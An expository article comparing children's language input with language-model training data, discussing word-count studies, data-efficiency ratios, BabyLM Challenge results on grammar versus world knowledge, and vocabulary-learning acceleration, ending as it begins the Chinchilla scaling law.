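# The data-efficiency gap between children and language models as evidence about inherited culture

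## The gap in numbers and the argument drawn from it

The data gap between children and language models is the difference between how much language a child hears and how much text developers use to train a model. A three-year-old who talks in sentences has heard somewhere between a few million and about 40 million words. Developers trained many of the models of 2026 on trillions. Psychologists treat the gap mainly as a puzzle about how children learn from so little. In debates about artificial intelligence, people more often cite it as evidence that models learn poorly and make up for it by absorbing what earlier generations wrote down.

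### How a language model learns

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. An English token averages slightly less than one word. During training, the model receives a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might follow. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the token that did follow more probable, and repeats this throughout the text. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or a list of facts. The model learns whatever regularities help it predict the next token, including grammar and facts.

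Developers measure the model's error by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token, averaged over the text. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit; at one in eight, it is 3 bits. Developers call this long first stage of training pretraining, and then train the model in shorter stages to follow instructions and solve problems.

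Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Let D(q) be the number of words a learner needs to reach skill level q. The model's D(q) divided by the child's D(q) is how many times as much data the model needs. This ratio is meaningful only if q is the same level of the same skill for both. A prior is whatever a learner brings to the data that makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. For example, a toddler who assumes that a new word names a whole object, rather than its colour or its handle, has a prior that lets them learn from much less speech.

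### Counting a child's words

The standard estimate multiplies words per hour by waking hours. Words per hour are harder to measure than waking hours, and researchers still argue about a study that two American psychologists published in the 1990s. *The Early Catastrophe* (Hart and Risley, 2003) describes how they recorded 42 families for an hour a month, from before the child's first birthday until the third, and transcribed the recordings. The average child heard 2,153 words an hour in a professional family, 1,251 in a working-class family and 616 in a family on welfare. Hart and Risley assumed a 14-hour waking day, or about 5,200 hours a year, and calculated totals of 11.2, 6.5 and 3.2 million words a year. Counted from birth, the totals at age three are roughly 34, 20 and 10 million.

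The lowest of these figures rests on six families. Sperry, Sperry and Miller later analysed recordings from five other American communities. In Brookings' *It's time to move beyond the word gap*, they report 1,048 words an hour in a poor part of South Baltimore and 1,838 in a poor African American community in Alabama. Those counts cover only what the main caregivers said to the child. Adding speech to the child from the rest of the family raised the totals by 17 to 58 percent, and adding talk the child could overhear raised them by 54 to 210 percent. The definition of "heard" can therefore change the total by a factor of three, nearly the ratio between Hart and Risley's professional and welfare families. Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, combined four studies and estimated that speech addressed to the child makes up 62 to 64 percent of everything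 the child hears, which puts the increase from other speech near the bottom of the 54 to 210 percent range.

In newer studies, the child wears a small recorder for a whole day, and software estimates the number of adult words spoken nearby, whether or not they were addressed to the child. For 88 nine-month-olds, *The Natural Language Environment of 9-Month-Old Infants in Sweden* gives a mean of 15,152 words in twelve hours, with a range from 2,720 to 37,599. For 84 two-year-olds, *Growing Up in a Digital World* gives a mean of 17,267 words a day, with a range from 4,228 to 34,418. The two means are equivalent to about 5.5 and 6.3 million words a year. Both are slightly below the figure for Hart and Risley's working-class families, even though the recorders also pick up overheard talk. Families are probably more talkative during an observer's visit, while a full day includes naps and long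 quiet stretches. The extremes also need some discounting, since one day's recording can't show whether a family is usually quiet or was quiet only that day.

Still, the spread between families is not just noise in the counting. Bergelson and colleagues (2023) collected more than 2,500 day-long recordings of 1,001 children in 12 countries. Children who heard more talk from adults produced more speech themselves, whereas their mothers' education made no significant difference to how much they spoke. (The influence may run both ways: a chatty toddler gets more conversation.)

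By far the densest record comes from *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026), which put cameras and microphones in the homes of 17 American infants for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. Software found the minutes in which an infant was in a room where somebody was speaking. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) reports transcripts of 6 to 27 million words each for eight of these infants. The true totals are probably higher, because the cameras went off after dinner and recorded nothing outside the home, and in a test the transcription software recovered only 59 percent of the words that a human annotator wrote down. Two human annotators agreed with each other no better, which suggests that family audio is hard to transcribe.

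Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, has done much of the work comparing such figures with those for language models. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, puts the child's input at 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million by age three. For his own calculations he uses a typical rate of 1,537 words of child-directed speech an hour, taken from hand-transcribed recordings of 42 children. (At Dupoux's figure of 400 milliseconds a word, that is about ten minutes of talk in each hour.) At twelve waking hours a day, or about 365 a month, the typical child hears 561,000 words a month and about 20 million by age three. One standard deviation is a factor of 1.71 in either direction, so children within one standard deviation of the typical rate hear between 12 and 35 million words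 by that age.

Estimates past age three are guesswork. Frank checked that the hourly rate stays flat as children grow, but only between 8 and 36 months, and older children spend their days at school, with friends and in front of screens. Extending his monthly range unchanged gives 14 to 144 million words by age 12 and 22 to 216 million by age 18. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) also allows for two or three books a week, or about 10 million words a year, and estimates a total of about 400 million words for a well-read 20-year-old.

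### From counts to a ratio

Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, so the firm numbers come from models whose weights anyone can download. All 41 models in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, have downloadable weights.

*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, reports a training set of 804,755,808,835 tokens, or about 0.8 trillion. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 12 trillion, including 10 trillion in the main stage. The table below shows each size divided by the child's total at several ages. It treats each token as a word, which slightly overstates the ratios.

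| Learner | Words heard or read | Ratio for Metis-1.6 (0.8 trillion tokens) | Ratio for Solar Open 2 (12 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 3 | 3.6 to 36 million | 22,000 to 220,000 | 330,000 to 3.3 million |
| Child of 12 | 14 to 144 million | 5,600 to 56,000 | 83,000 to 830,000 |
| Youth of 18 | 22 to 216 million | 3,700 to 37,000 | 56,000 to 560,000 |
| Well-read adult of 20 | 400 million | 2,000 | 30,000 |

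Published ratios differ mostly because writers choose different cells of a table like this one. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) compares 10 to 100 million words for a child with 1 to 10 trillion for many current models, a ratio of between ten thousand and a million. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes a nearly million-fold difference. He assumes about 2,000 words an hour for a person, or 200 million by adulthood, which is close to the top of Frank's range, and tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for the most capable models. The token figure is his own estimate, and a million-fold difference from his adult would require a training set of 200 trillion tokens, far larger than the two documented ones here.

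The ratio is also much larger for a recent model than for an older one, whichever cell is chosen. According to Frank's 2023 article, developers trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on about half a trillion tokens, which makes its ratio less than a twentieth of the one for Solar Open 2. Children had not changed between the two models, and it would be strange to conclude that language models had become worse at learning. Developers use so much text because more text lowers the loss. The size of a training run therefore reflects how much text a developer could collect and pay for, and it gives only an upper limit on how much the model needed for any particular skill.

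### What the counts leave out

Neither count in the ratio fully describes how much language the learner processed. A model can process more tokens than its training collection contains, because developers often train on the same text more than once. Solar Open 2's 12 trillion tokens include 1 trillion that its developers selected from text already in the main stage. Small collections are repeated much more. When Frank trained models on 24 million words of transcribed speech with children, to approximate what a three-year-old has heard, he made 20 passes over the text, so each model processed the equivalent of 480 million words. Raviv and Tsyhanov's team compare the usual practice to a child reliving the first three years over and over in shuffled order. They built a learning program that goes through each day's speech in sequence and then replays a limited sample from earlier days, as the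 brain seems to do in sleep. If children do rehearse in this way, the number of words they hear also understates how many they process, though nobody knows by how much.

A model's training-data count can also leave out the data used to train an earlier model it was built from. The developers of Solar Open 2 initialized it with part of Solar Open 1, which had already been trained.

The word counts also leave out practice. In reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Patel writes that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common form of this training has the model produce hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. The pretraining count includes none of that text. Children practise as well, and the usual word counts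 leave out most of their babbling and talking to themselves.

The largest omission from the child's side of the comparison is non-linguistic input. Children also see, touch and hear the world around them, and Patel's rough conversion of this input into tokens gives tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood.

All these corrections are uncertain. Correcting the model's count for repeated passes, the borrowed start and the practice widens the gap, while counting the child's sensory experience would narrow it if that experience can substitute for text.

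### Why children might need less

Frank's 2023 article offers three compatible explanations for the difference. One is evolution. Infants may be born with what some psychologists call core knowledge, an early grasp of objects, agents and events that later concepts build on, or with brains wired to acquire that knowledge quickly. Either way, the child would start with a strong prior that evolved over many generations.

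Another candidate is the sensory experience that comes with the words. A child who hears "cup" usually has a cup to look at and reach for, while a model has to work out what cups are like mostly from the words used around "cup". Frank's third candidate is social. Much of the speech a child hears comes in exchanges the child takes part in, and adults simplify some of it by using shorter sentences and fewer different words. Pretraining text doesn't respond to anything the model produces. In support of the social explanation, Frank mentions that chatbots became good at conversation once developers trained them on people's reactions to their answers, though that is better evidence about how to turn a model into a polite assistant than about how people learn a first language.

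Frank adds that part of the apparent gap may come from the tests, since researchers give models complicated reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help from the experimenter. But he does not expect fairer tests to close the gap, because human adults pass most of the evaluations that developers give to language models despite having encountered far less language.

These explanations all address how children learn from so little data, and none of them depends on what the extra text contains. The argument about inherited culture concerns what a model learns from its trillions of tokens.

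### The argument

The argument uses two more terms. Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that grow over generations because each generation keeps and improves what it received. Nobody could invent calculus or a sailing ship from scratch in one lifetime, but people who inherit the earlier steps can add the next. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, including work it wasn't specially prepared for. Some definitions are stricter.

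The argument then runs as follows.

1. The data gap is real: a language model trains on thousands to about a million times more language than a child hears.
2. The child and the model reach comparable competence, so the ratio between their data measures the ratio between their abilities to learn.
3. The child has no other large source of information that could take the place of the missing words.
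4. The model's extra data is the cultural record, meaning the text and other material that people have produced and kept, and the model's abilities come from it.

It follows that language models are weak individual learners that inherit more than a child does. If so, this matters for AGI, because a system that depends on an existing record should do badly where there is no record yet, such as in a new job or at the frontier of a science. Patel defends much of the claim about weak learning and concludes that people are on a different learning curve.

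The safest premise is that the gap is real. Counting overheard speech can triple the child's total, and converting tokens into words lowers the model's, but the smallest ratio in the table above is still 2,000. Hart and Risley wrote that their own extrapolation might be too high by half but was not wrong by a factor of ten. Roughly the same is true of the literature as a whole. To close the gap, an error would have to be at least a hundred times larger than the disagreements among researchers who count words.

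The argument depends much more on the claim of comparable competence. Dividing 12 trillion by 20 million gives a ratio of data consumed. This equals the ratio of data needed, D(q) for the model over D(q) for the child, only if both learners stopped at the same level of competence, q. They plainly did not, since Metis-1.6 was trained on scientific articles and computer code that no three-year-old has read or been trained to predict. If most of the trillions went into knowledge that the child never acquires, the ratio compares the data used to learn different things. The highest ratios in the table come from the youngest children, who have the least in common with the model. An adult is a better match, and the ratio for adults falls to thousands or tens of thousands.

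But that reply has limits. Adults do well on most of the tests developers use, as Frank says, and the ratio for adults is still very large. He also points out that a child at the bottom of the range, with 100,000 words a month, can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Some difference in efficiency would probably remain even if people and models were compared fairly on the same skills. Its size has to be measured separately for grammar, facts and reasoning, because it may differ among them.

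Frank's three explanations all bear on the claim that the child has no other large source of information. If evolution supplied a strong prior, or if a child learns much through sight and conversation, then the child is not relying on 20 million words alone, and the gap in words exaggerates the gap in learning. A defender of the claim can accept that genes and senses contribute something but maintain that the contribution is too small, or of the wrong kind, to replace trillions of tokens. The meaning of "learning ability" also matters, because a strong prior might make a person a better learner than a model even if the brain adjusts to new data no better than the model does.

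The first half of the premise, about the cultural record, is close to a plain description. Metis-1.6's developers list web text, books, scientific articles, code, mathematics and reference works, nearly all of them the kind of thing people write for other people. The second half, that the abilities come from this material, is a causal claim. Patel's best evidence for it concerns the stages after pretraining, where he says each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write sample solutions and marking schemes. That is closer to teaching than to inheritance, though the experts are still supplying human knowledge. But no person wrote the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, and what it learns from the successful ones is not simply copied from the record.

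In the conclusion, "weak" refers only to data efficiency. A model processes more text in months than a person could read in many lifetimes, and developers can then run any number of copies of it, so a learner that uses data inefficiently may still be cheap. Its inefficiency implies a limit on AGI only if general intelligence requires learning from little data.

Children also inherit from their culture, though the conclusion suggests that they learn while models inherit. Earlier speakers made the distinctions behind words for numbers, days of the week and cousins, and a child gets these ready-made, along with the grammar for combining them. Of the words that Hart and Risley recorded from each child by age three, between 86 and 98 percent also appeared in the recordings of the child's own parents. The child's 20 million words are therefore a cultural inheritance, as are the model's 12 trillion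 tokens. The child's inheritance is far smaller, but people who already knew the language chose the words, often for that particular child. The premises don't establish how much of the child's efficiency is due to the child and how much to the inheritance.

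## What the extra text teaches: grammar compared with knowledge of the world

Children and language models don't end up with the same skills, so a fair comparison has to take one kind of skill at a time. Knowing English involves two quite different kinds. The first, which researchers often call formal competence, is command of the language itself, including which word orders are possible, how verbs agree with their subjects, and what the words mean. The second, often called functional competence, is knowledge that people express in the language, such as the boiling point of water or where a ball ends up after somebody kicks it. People can have one without the other. For example, a chemist who moves abroad still knows chemistry but has to learn the grammar of the new language. The two kinds of skill may therefore also take very different amounts of text to learn.

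### The BabyLM Challenge

The most direct way to find out what the extra text teaches is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears and see what it learns. A group of linguists and computer scientists has run a yearly competition of this kind, the BabyLM Challenge, since 2023. In its Strict-Small track, entrants may train a model on at most 10 million words, which is about what a child hears in the first two to five years of life, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023). The limit in the Strict track is 100 million, somewhat more than an American child has heard by the start of adolescence, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

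According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the 100-million-word collection that the BabyLM organisers supplied for 2025 had 29 million words of transcribed conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from the Simple English Wikipedia and the rest from conversations between adults. Entrants can replace this with other text if they stay within the word limit. The organisers have also allowed images and feedback from a teacher model, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither had beaten plain text by the end of the 2025 round.

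The main grammar test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical detail, and only one is acceptable. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives the example "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". The model gets a point if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the other, so random guessing would score 50 percent. The pairs cover 12 areas of grammar, from simple agreement to limits on how questions can be formed.

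Twenty paid adults each judged 335 pairs to provide BLiMP's human score. Individual adults agreed with the answer key on about 89 percent of pairs, and their pooled judgments agreed with it on 96 percent. The competition uses the lower figure as its human baseline.

EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) applies the same method to facts about everyday situations. The model should assign a higher probability to a statement when it follows a description that fits it than when it follows one that doesn't. This requires some grasp of differences such as left and right or helping and hindering. In another test, the model reads about people putting things into numbered boxes and taking them out, and has to pick what a box now contains from five options.

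### Grammar from 100 million words

Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel won both text tracks in 2023 with ELC-BERT, a network in which each layer can draw on all the earlier layers instead of only the one before. They won again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which trains both on predicting the next word and on filling in words hidden in the middle of a passage. In 2025, the organisers gave separate prizes for test scores and for resemblance to human language processing. The test-score prize in the Strict track went to Simple Diffusion, which learns by restoring text in which a varying share of the words is hidden. The Strict-Small winner, AMLM-Hard-Decay, also fills in hidden words, but its training concentrates on the ones it predicts badly.

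The table gives these models' grammar scores. The 2026 entry is the highest English score that *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) found on the competition's public leaderboard on 6 May, well before the round closed.

| Learner | Training text | BLiMP pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (2023) | 10 million words | 80% |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 10 million words | 81% |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (2025) | 10 million words | 71% |
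| ELC-BERT (2023) | 100 million words | 85% |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 100 million words | 86% |
| Simple Diffusion (2025) | 100 million words | 77% |
| Leaderboard's best, May 2026 | 100 million words | 81% |
| GPT-2, next-word prediction only | 100 million words | 75% |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion words | 87% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| Individual adults | | 89% |

The winners of the 2023 and 2024 BabyLM Challenges, trained on 100 million words, scored slightly higher on this test than Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 20,000 times as much text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-BERT only 2.5 points below the human baseline, which leaves very little room for training on trillions of tokens to improve the score.

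However, those two winners had help that no child gets. In the first two rounds, entrants could run a model through its text as often as they liked, and the organisers noticed in 2024 that more passes gave better scores. They judged dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, and from 2025 they allowed ten. That limit seems to have lowered scores considerably. GPT-BERT scored 81.2 percent with 10 million words in 2024, but the version that the organisers supplied as a baseline for 2026 scored 71.7, according to *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026). The two versions also learned from different text. Only a third of the 2024 winner's text came from the BabyLM collection, and the rest was educational web pages and textbook-style articles written by another language model. The limit on passes may therefore not explain the whole 9.5-point difference, but it is the most likely reason scores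 fell in 2025. New methods did not make up the loss at 100 million words, where the winner averaged 58.4 across the language tests, while the organisers' rerun of GPT-BERT under the new rule reached 63.0.

The winning models also practise filling in hidden words using the words on both sides of the gap, whereas a listener has only the words that came before. GPT-2 is trained only to predict the next word, and with 100 million words of training text it scores nine points lower than Llama 2. So for ordinary next-word predictors, more text (or a bigger network, since Llama 2 has far more weights) still improves grammar somewhat. Every model here is also trained on text already divided into words, but an infant has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound.

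### World knowledge from the same words

The EWoK scores look very different. The best entry of 2024 got 58.4 percent, when guessing would get 50. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the top leaderboard score for 100-million-word models was 59.5 percent when the paper was written. Models limited to 10 million words do no better than chance on the harder tests. In 2026, the organisers' GPT-2 baseline named the contents of the box correctly 19 percent of the time, when guessing among the five options would get 20. On a test of whether an invented animal has the properties of its kind, the same model got 52 percent, when guessing would get 50.

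So a model trained on about as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard can score nearly as well as an adult on sentences like the ones about Mary's bike, while still being poor at inferring what follows from a simple situation.

Researchers had seen signs of this split before the competition began. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the original, which was trained on about 30 billion. The models learned most of the grammatical and semantic features in the tests from 10 to 100 million words. On BLiMP, the models trained on 1, 10 and 100 million words scored 59, 73 and 80 percent. Commonsense knowledge and the skills needed for tasks such as answering questions about a passage took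 far more text and kept improving into the billions of words.

The grammar half of that result has since moved. ELC-BERT got from 10 million words the score for which the 2021 models had needed 100 million, so better design saved about nine tenths of the text. (The saving may be a little smaller than it looks, because the organisers of the 2023 round removed test sentences containing words that hardly occur in the 10-million-word collection.)

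A subtler test, of what models learn from ambiguous examples, gave a similar result. Suppose that every sentence in one group contains both an adjective and the word "the", and that no sentence in the other group contains either. A model could learn to sort them by the grammatical category or just by the one word, and researchers find out which by showing it sentences that contain only one of the two. Earlier work had found that models like RoBERTa needed more than a billion words before they favoured grammatical rules overall. ELC-BERT leaned towards grammatical rules after 100 million, although most of the other entries still relied on surface features.

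Small models improved quickly at grammar once people tried, but the same effort has so far done little for world knowledge. After three rounds of entries, the best score on EWoK is still within ten points of guessing. The simplest explanation is that the 100 million words mostly don't contain this knowledge, or contain it too sparsely for current methods to extract. A better method may still do for everyday knowledge what ELC-BERT did for grammar.

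### How little of the record is grammar

An estimate of how much a speaker has to store makes the first finding less surprising. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) adds up what an adult English speaker knows about the language: its speech sounds, the forms, meanings and frequencies of its words, and its syntax. The best guess is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with a wide margin on either side. Roughly 12 million of those bits are for the meanings of some 40,000 words, and only about 700 are for syntax.

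The syntax figure comes from counting the ways the words of sample sentences could be grouped, then calculating how many bits it takes to single out the right grouping. A linguist could easily argue that this misses much of what speakers know. But even if the figure were a hundred times too low, syntax would still be less than one percent of the total.

Solar Open 2's 12 trillion tokens, at about four characters each, make some 48 terabytes of text, around 30 million times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for knowledge of English. Text is repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates how much information the training set contains. But even if the text could be compressed to a hundredth of its size, knowledge of English would be a tiny part of what was left, and most of the rest would be knowledge of the things people wrote about.

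The estimate is also plausible given how much language a child hears. Learning 12.5 million bits over 18 years means learning about 1,900 a day. At Frank's typical rate, a child hears about 18,000 words a day, so they have to retain roughly one bit about the language for every ten words.

The two kinds of knowledge are less separate than they appear from these numbers, because nearly all of the 1.5 megabytes is word meaning, and a person who knows what "piano" means already knows something about pianos.

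A model's abilities closely follow the content of its training text, as an experiment with school material shows. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered educational web pages down to what American schools teach up to fifth grade, when children are ten or eleven, leaving 88 billion tokens. They trained models of three sizes on that text and, for comparison, models of the same designs on the same number of tokens of unfiltered text. Making the filtered models larger, training them further on mathematics problems and putting examples in the prompt all improved their performance on primary-school material, but did little for material beyond the curriculum. At a far smaller scale, *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) reports that training on Wikipedia helped models with tests of meaning, whereas training on speech to children helped models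 learning a single language with grammatical judgments.

If a model's abilities depend on the content of its training text in this way, then a model trained on trillions of tokens of law, chemistry and programming has used most of them to learn those subjects.

The same experiment suggests that this may not explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues' models covered roughly what a fifth-grader is taught, but they were trained on 88 billion tokens. By Frank's estimates, a twelve-year-old has heard at most 144 million words, about one six-hundredth of that. The researchers were not trying to use as little text as possible, so 88 billion is only an upper limit on what the models needed, as the training totals are for commercial models. Even so, models may still need far more text than children do to learn a fairly childlike body of knowledge.

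### What small models still get wrong

Even in grammar, 100 million words may not be enough for a language model to learn everything a child masters. Most of BLiMP tests constructions that are very common in ordinary text, but linguists who study how children learn language have long been more interested in rules for which a child hears very few examples that reveal the rule.

English yes-or-no questions are the standard case. To turn "The boy who is crying can swim" into a question, a speaker moves "can" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "Is the boy who crying can swim?" Both rules give the right result for a simple sentence such as "The boy can swim", and most of what a child hears is simple sentences. Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on 9.6 million words of transcribed conversations with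 children and checked which rule the networks followed. Bazin and colleagues report that one followed the main-clause rule in 26 percent of the test cases and the other in 15 percent.

A 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues covers four constructions of this sort, all of which children acquire early. GPT-2 models trained on 10 million words got 65 percent of its sentence pairs right, and those trained on 50 million got 69 percent. With either amount, they did hardly better than chance on forming questions. By about the age of five, children have heard roughly 50 million words and, according to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite, process syntax much as adults do. GPT-2 therefore learns these constructions less well than children do from a similar number of words.

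This also limits what follows from Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate that knowledge of syntax takes seven hundred bits to store. A rule may take only a few bits to store and still require a great deal of text to learn, if the sentences that reveal it are rare.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results don't show that a learner can acquire syntax without a built-in bias towards the right kind of rule. They add that the results don't rule this out either, since any failure may only reflect how current models are designed. Wilcox and colleagues, who help to organise the competition, are more impressed by how much the models learn, but agree that they don't yet learn in a way that is plausible for a human mind.

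Conversation is another weak point for models. Charpentier and colleagues single out a study that tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer or leaving out information the listener needs. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

Some researchers look at mistakes instead of scores. Children learning English make characteristic errors: they say "goed" and "mouses", leave out subjects, or call every four-legged animal a dog. A model that learned as children do should go through a similar stage. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* describes an attempt to produce such a stage by restricting GPT-2. The researchers built versions with fewer layers, fewer attention heads (the parts that relate one word to another), smaller internal representations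 of words, a shorter stretch of visible text or less training, and compared their output with children's speech. None of the versions produced childlike patterns. Models can also learn words in a different order from children. On the 2026 leaderboard, the order in which the 100-million-word GPT-2 baseline learned words had a slight negative correlation with the order for children.

These differences are weaker evidence of a gap than the failures with questions are. They show that the model learns the language in a different way, which could in principle require less data. Children's speech is also shaped by things that have little to do with efficiency, such as a short memory and what they want at the moment. A model that never said "goed" might simply have skipped an unnecessary step. But the errors are evidence against using a model's progress as a stand-in for a child's, so it is risky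 to take a near-human score on BLiMP as a sign that the model knows the rest of what a five-year-old knows.

### A ratio for each skill

These results allow a rough estimate, for some individual skills, of the ratio of words a model needs to words a child needs. For the grammar in BLiMP, the best models need around 100 million words. If a child reaches the same level by age five with about 50 million, the ratio is about two. It rises to about 20 if ten passes over the text count as ten times the words, and higher still for the winners of 2023 and 2024, which had no limit on passes. Even so, it is far smaller than the raw ratio of at least 330,000 between Solar Open 2 and a three-year-old. Most of that larger ratio comes from the words used to teach the model things the child doesn't know.

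Nobody can yet give a ratio for questions like the one about the crying boy, because the small models in these experiments never reached the child's level. For everyday knowledge, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models need billions of words, which would make the ratio at least 20 and perhaps in the hundreds or thousands. A real gap in data efficiency therefore remains after the correction, and it appears to be widest in knowledge of ordinary situations. Word counts are also least fair to the model there, since a child learns where a kicked ball goes mostly by watching and kicking balls.

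## How much children and models learn from each additional word

The ratios for grammar and everyday knowledge compare total numbers of words, so they don't show how the learning was spread over those words. A child might learn more than a model from every word from birth onwards, or might learn slowly at first and faster later. Vocabulary is useful for distinguishing these possibilities because researchers can repeatedly count the words a child says as the child grows.

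### Buckets that fill faster with age

Frank used five collections of vocabulary checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. A parent had completed at least three checklists for each child, marking which of several hundred common words the child said.

Psychologists often picture word learning as filling buckets. Each word is a bucket, each time the child hears the word a drop falls in, and when the bucket is full the child knows the word. If every drop is the same size, vocabulary can still take off suddenly, because many buckets may fill at around the same time. Frank's model, the "accelerating accumulator", allows the drops to grow:

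log(P / (1 − P)) = ξ + κ · log(t / 18) + log H − δ

Here P is the probability that a child says a particular word at t months, and P / (1 − P) is the odds. The word's difficulty is δ, the child's basic efficiency is ξ, and H is the waking hours in a month, which Frank treats as the same for everyone. The interesting term is the exponent, κ. Children hear speech at a fairly steady rate over these ages, so age can stand in for the amount of speech heard. If κ is 1, doubling the experience doubles the odds. If κ is larger than 1, later experience raises the odds more than the same amount of earlier experience.

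Suppose a child has an even chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months. For the chance to reach 90 percent, the odds must grow ninefold. If κ is 1, that happens at 180 months, when the child is 15. If κ is 12, it happens at 24 months.

Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five collections, and in his fitted model, 99.5 percent of children have a κ above 1. When he fixed κ at 1, the fitted model gave implausible ages. To account for how quickly individual words appear, it had to spread the words on the checklists over ages from 5 to 254 months, which would mean children learn some of these toddler words at 21.

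His own illustration uses a word learned early and a word learned late. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. With κ at 12, an hour of speech at 36 months adds 2^11, or about 2,000, times as much to the buckets as an hour at 18 months. (That number shouldn't be read as a measure of brainpower. It is a change in odds, and on that scale going from a 10 percent chance of saying a word to a 90 percent chance already counts as an 81-fold increase.)

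### Language models on the same measure

A language model doesn't start saying words one by one, so Frank tracked the probability GPT-2 gave to each checklist word where that word occurred in speech held out from training. This probability rises along an S-shaped curve during training, and the curve's steepness can be expressed in the same units as κ.

He did this in two ways. He tested the same model repeatedly during its 20 passes over the 24 million words of speech with children. He also trained 180 separate models on 18 amounts of text, from half a million words to the full 24 million, and compared the finished models. This second method is more like growing up. Both methods gave an exponent close to 1. The median over 609 words was 1.16, and half the words had exponents between 0.93 and 1.46.

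Frank measured children and models with different statistical tools, which might explain the gap between them. To check, he applied the models' curve-fitting procedure to the children's data and got exponents from 6.3 to 10.2. Pooling many children makes the curves look flatter than any one child's, and after he corrected for this, the estimates rose to between 10.4 and 13.8. The models' low exponents don't seem peculiar to GPT-2, since he found similar ones in published results for four kinds of network trained on books and Wikipedia.

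Each doubling of the text removed a constant share, about a fifth, of the loss that training could still remove from Frank's models. The share of remaining error that children removed with more data grew as they got older.

### What the acceleration could be

This striking contrast is in how quickly learning speeds up, and a child may well begin from a very low level. On this account, children become efficient word learners as they develop, and a one-year-old is not yet especially efficient.

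Frank suggests two reasons why children learn more from each word as they get older. Memory and the speed of recognising words improve a great deal in the first three years, so an older child gets more from the same sentence. Children also use the language they already know. Someone who knows every word in "Look at the ibex on the rock" except "ibex" can work out what it refers to, and a child who has noticed that objects with the same name usually have similar shapes can guess what else a new name applies to. If the second source is larger, some of the child's efficiency comes from the inherited language itself.

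The study can't show which source matters more, because it relies on statistical fit and didn't vary the children's experience. An effect of age could reflect anything that changes as a child grows, including control of the tongue and the wish to talk. A child who learned to understand words at a steady rate, but whose speech became clearer between 18 and 24 months, would also produce a high κ. Frank analysed the words children say, not those they understand, and notes that the checklists partly measure how talkative a child is. The checklists are generally reliable for tracking vocabulary, but most children had too few of them for a trustworthy estimate of their individual exponent.

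The measures for children and models also differ in a way that no correction removes. A child either says a word or doesn't, whereas the probability a model assigns to a word can rise gradually long before that word becomes the model's top prediction. The true difference in acceleration may therefore be smaller than 12 against 1, though only a very large distortion would eliminate it.

### The scaling law

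Steady returns are what researchers have come to expect of language models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and about 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summed up the results in a formula, usually called the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they built with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of weights (usually called parameters), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the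 loss falls as the model and the training text grow.

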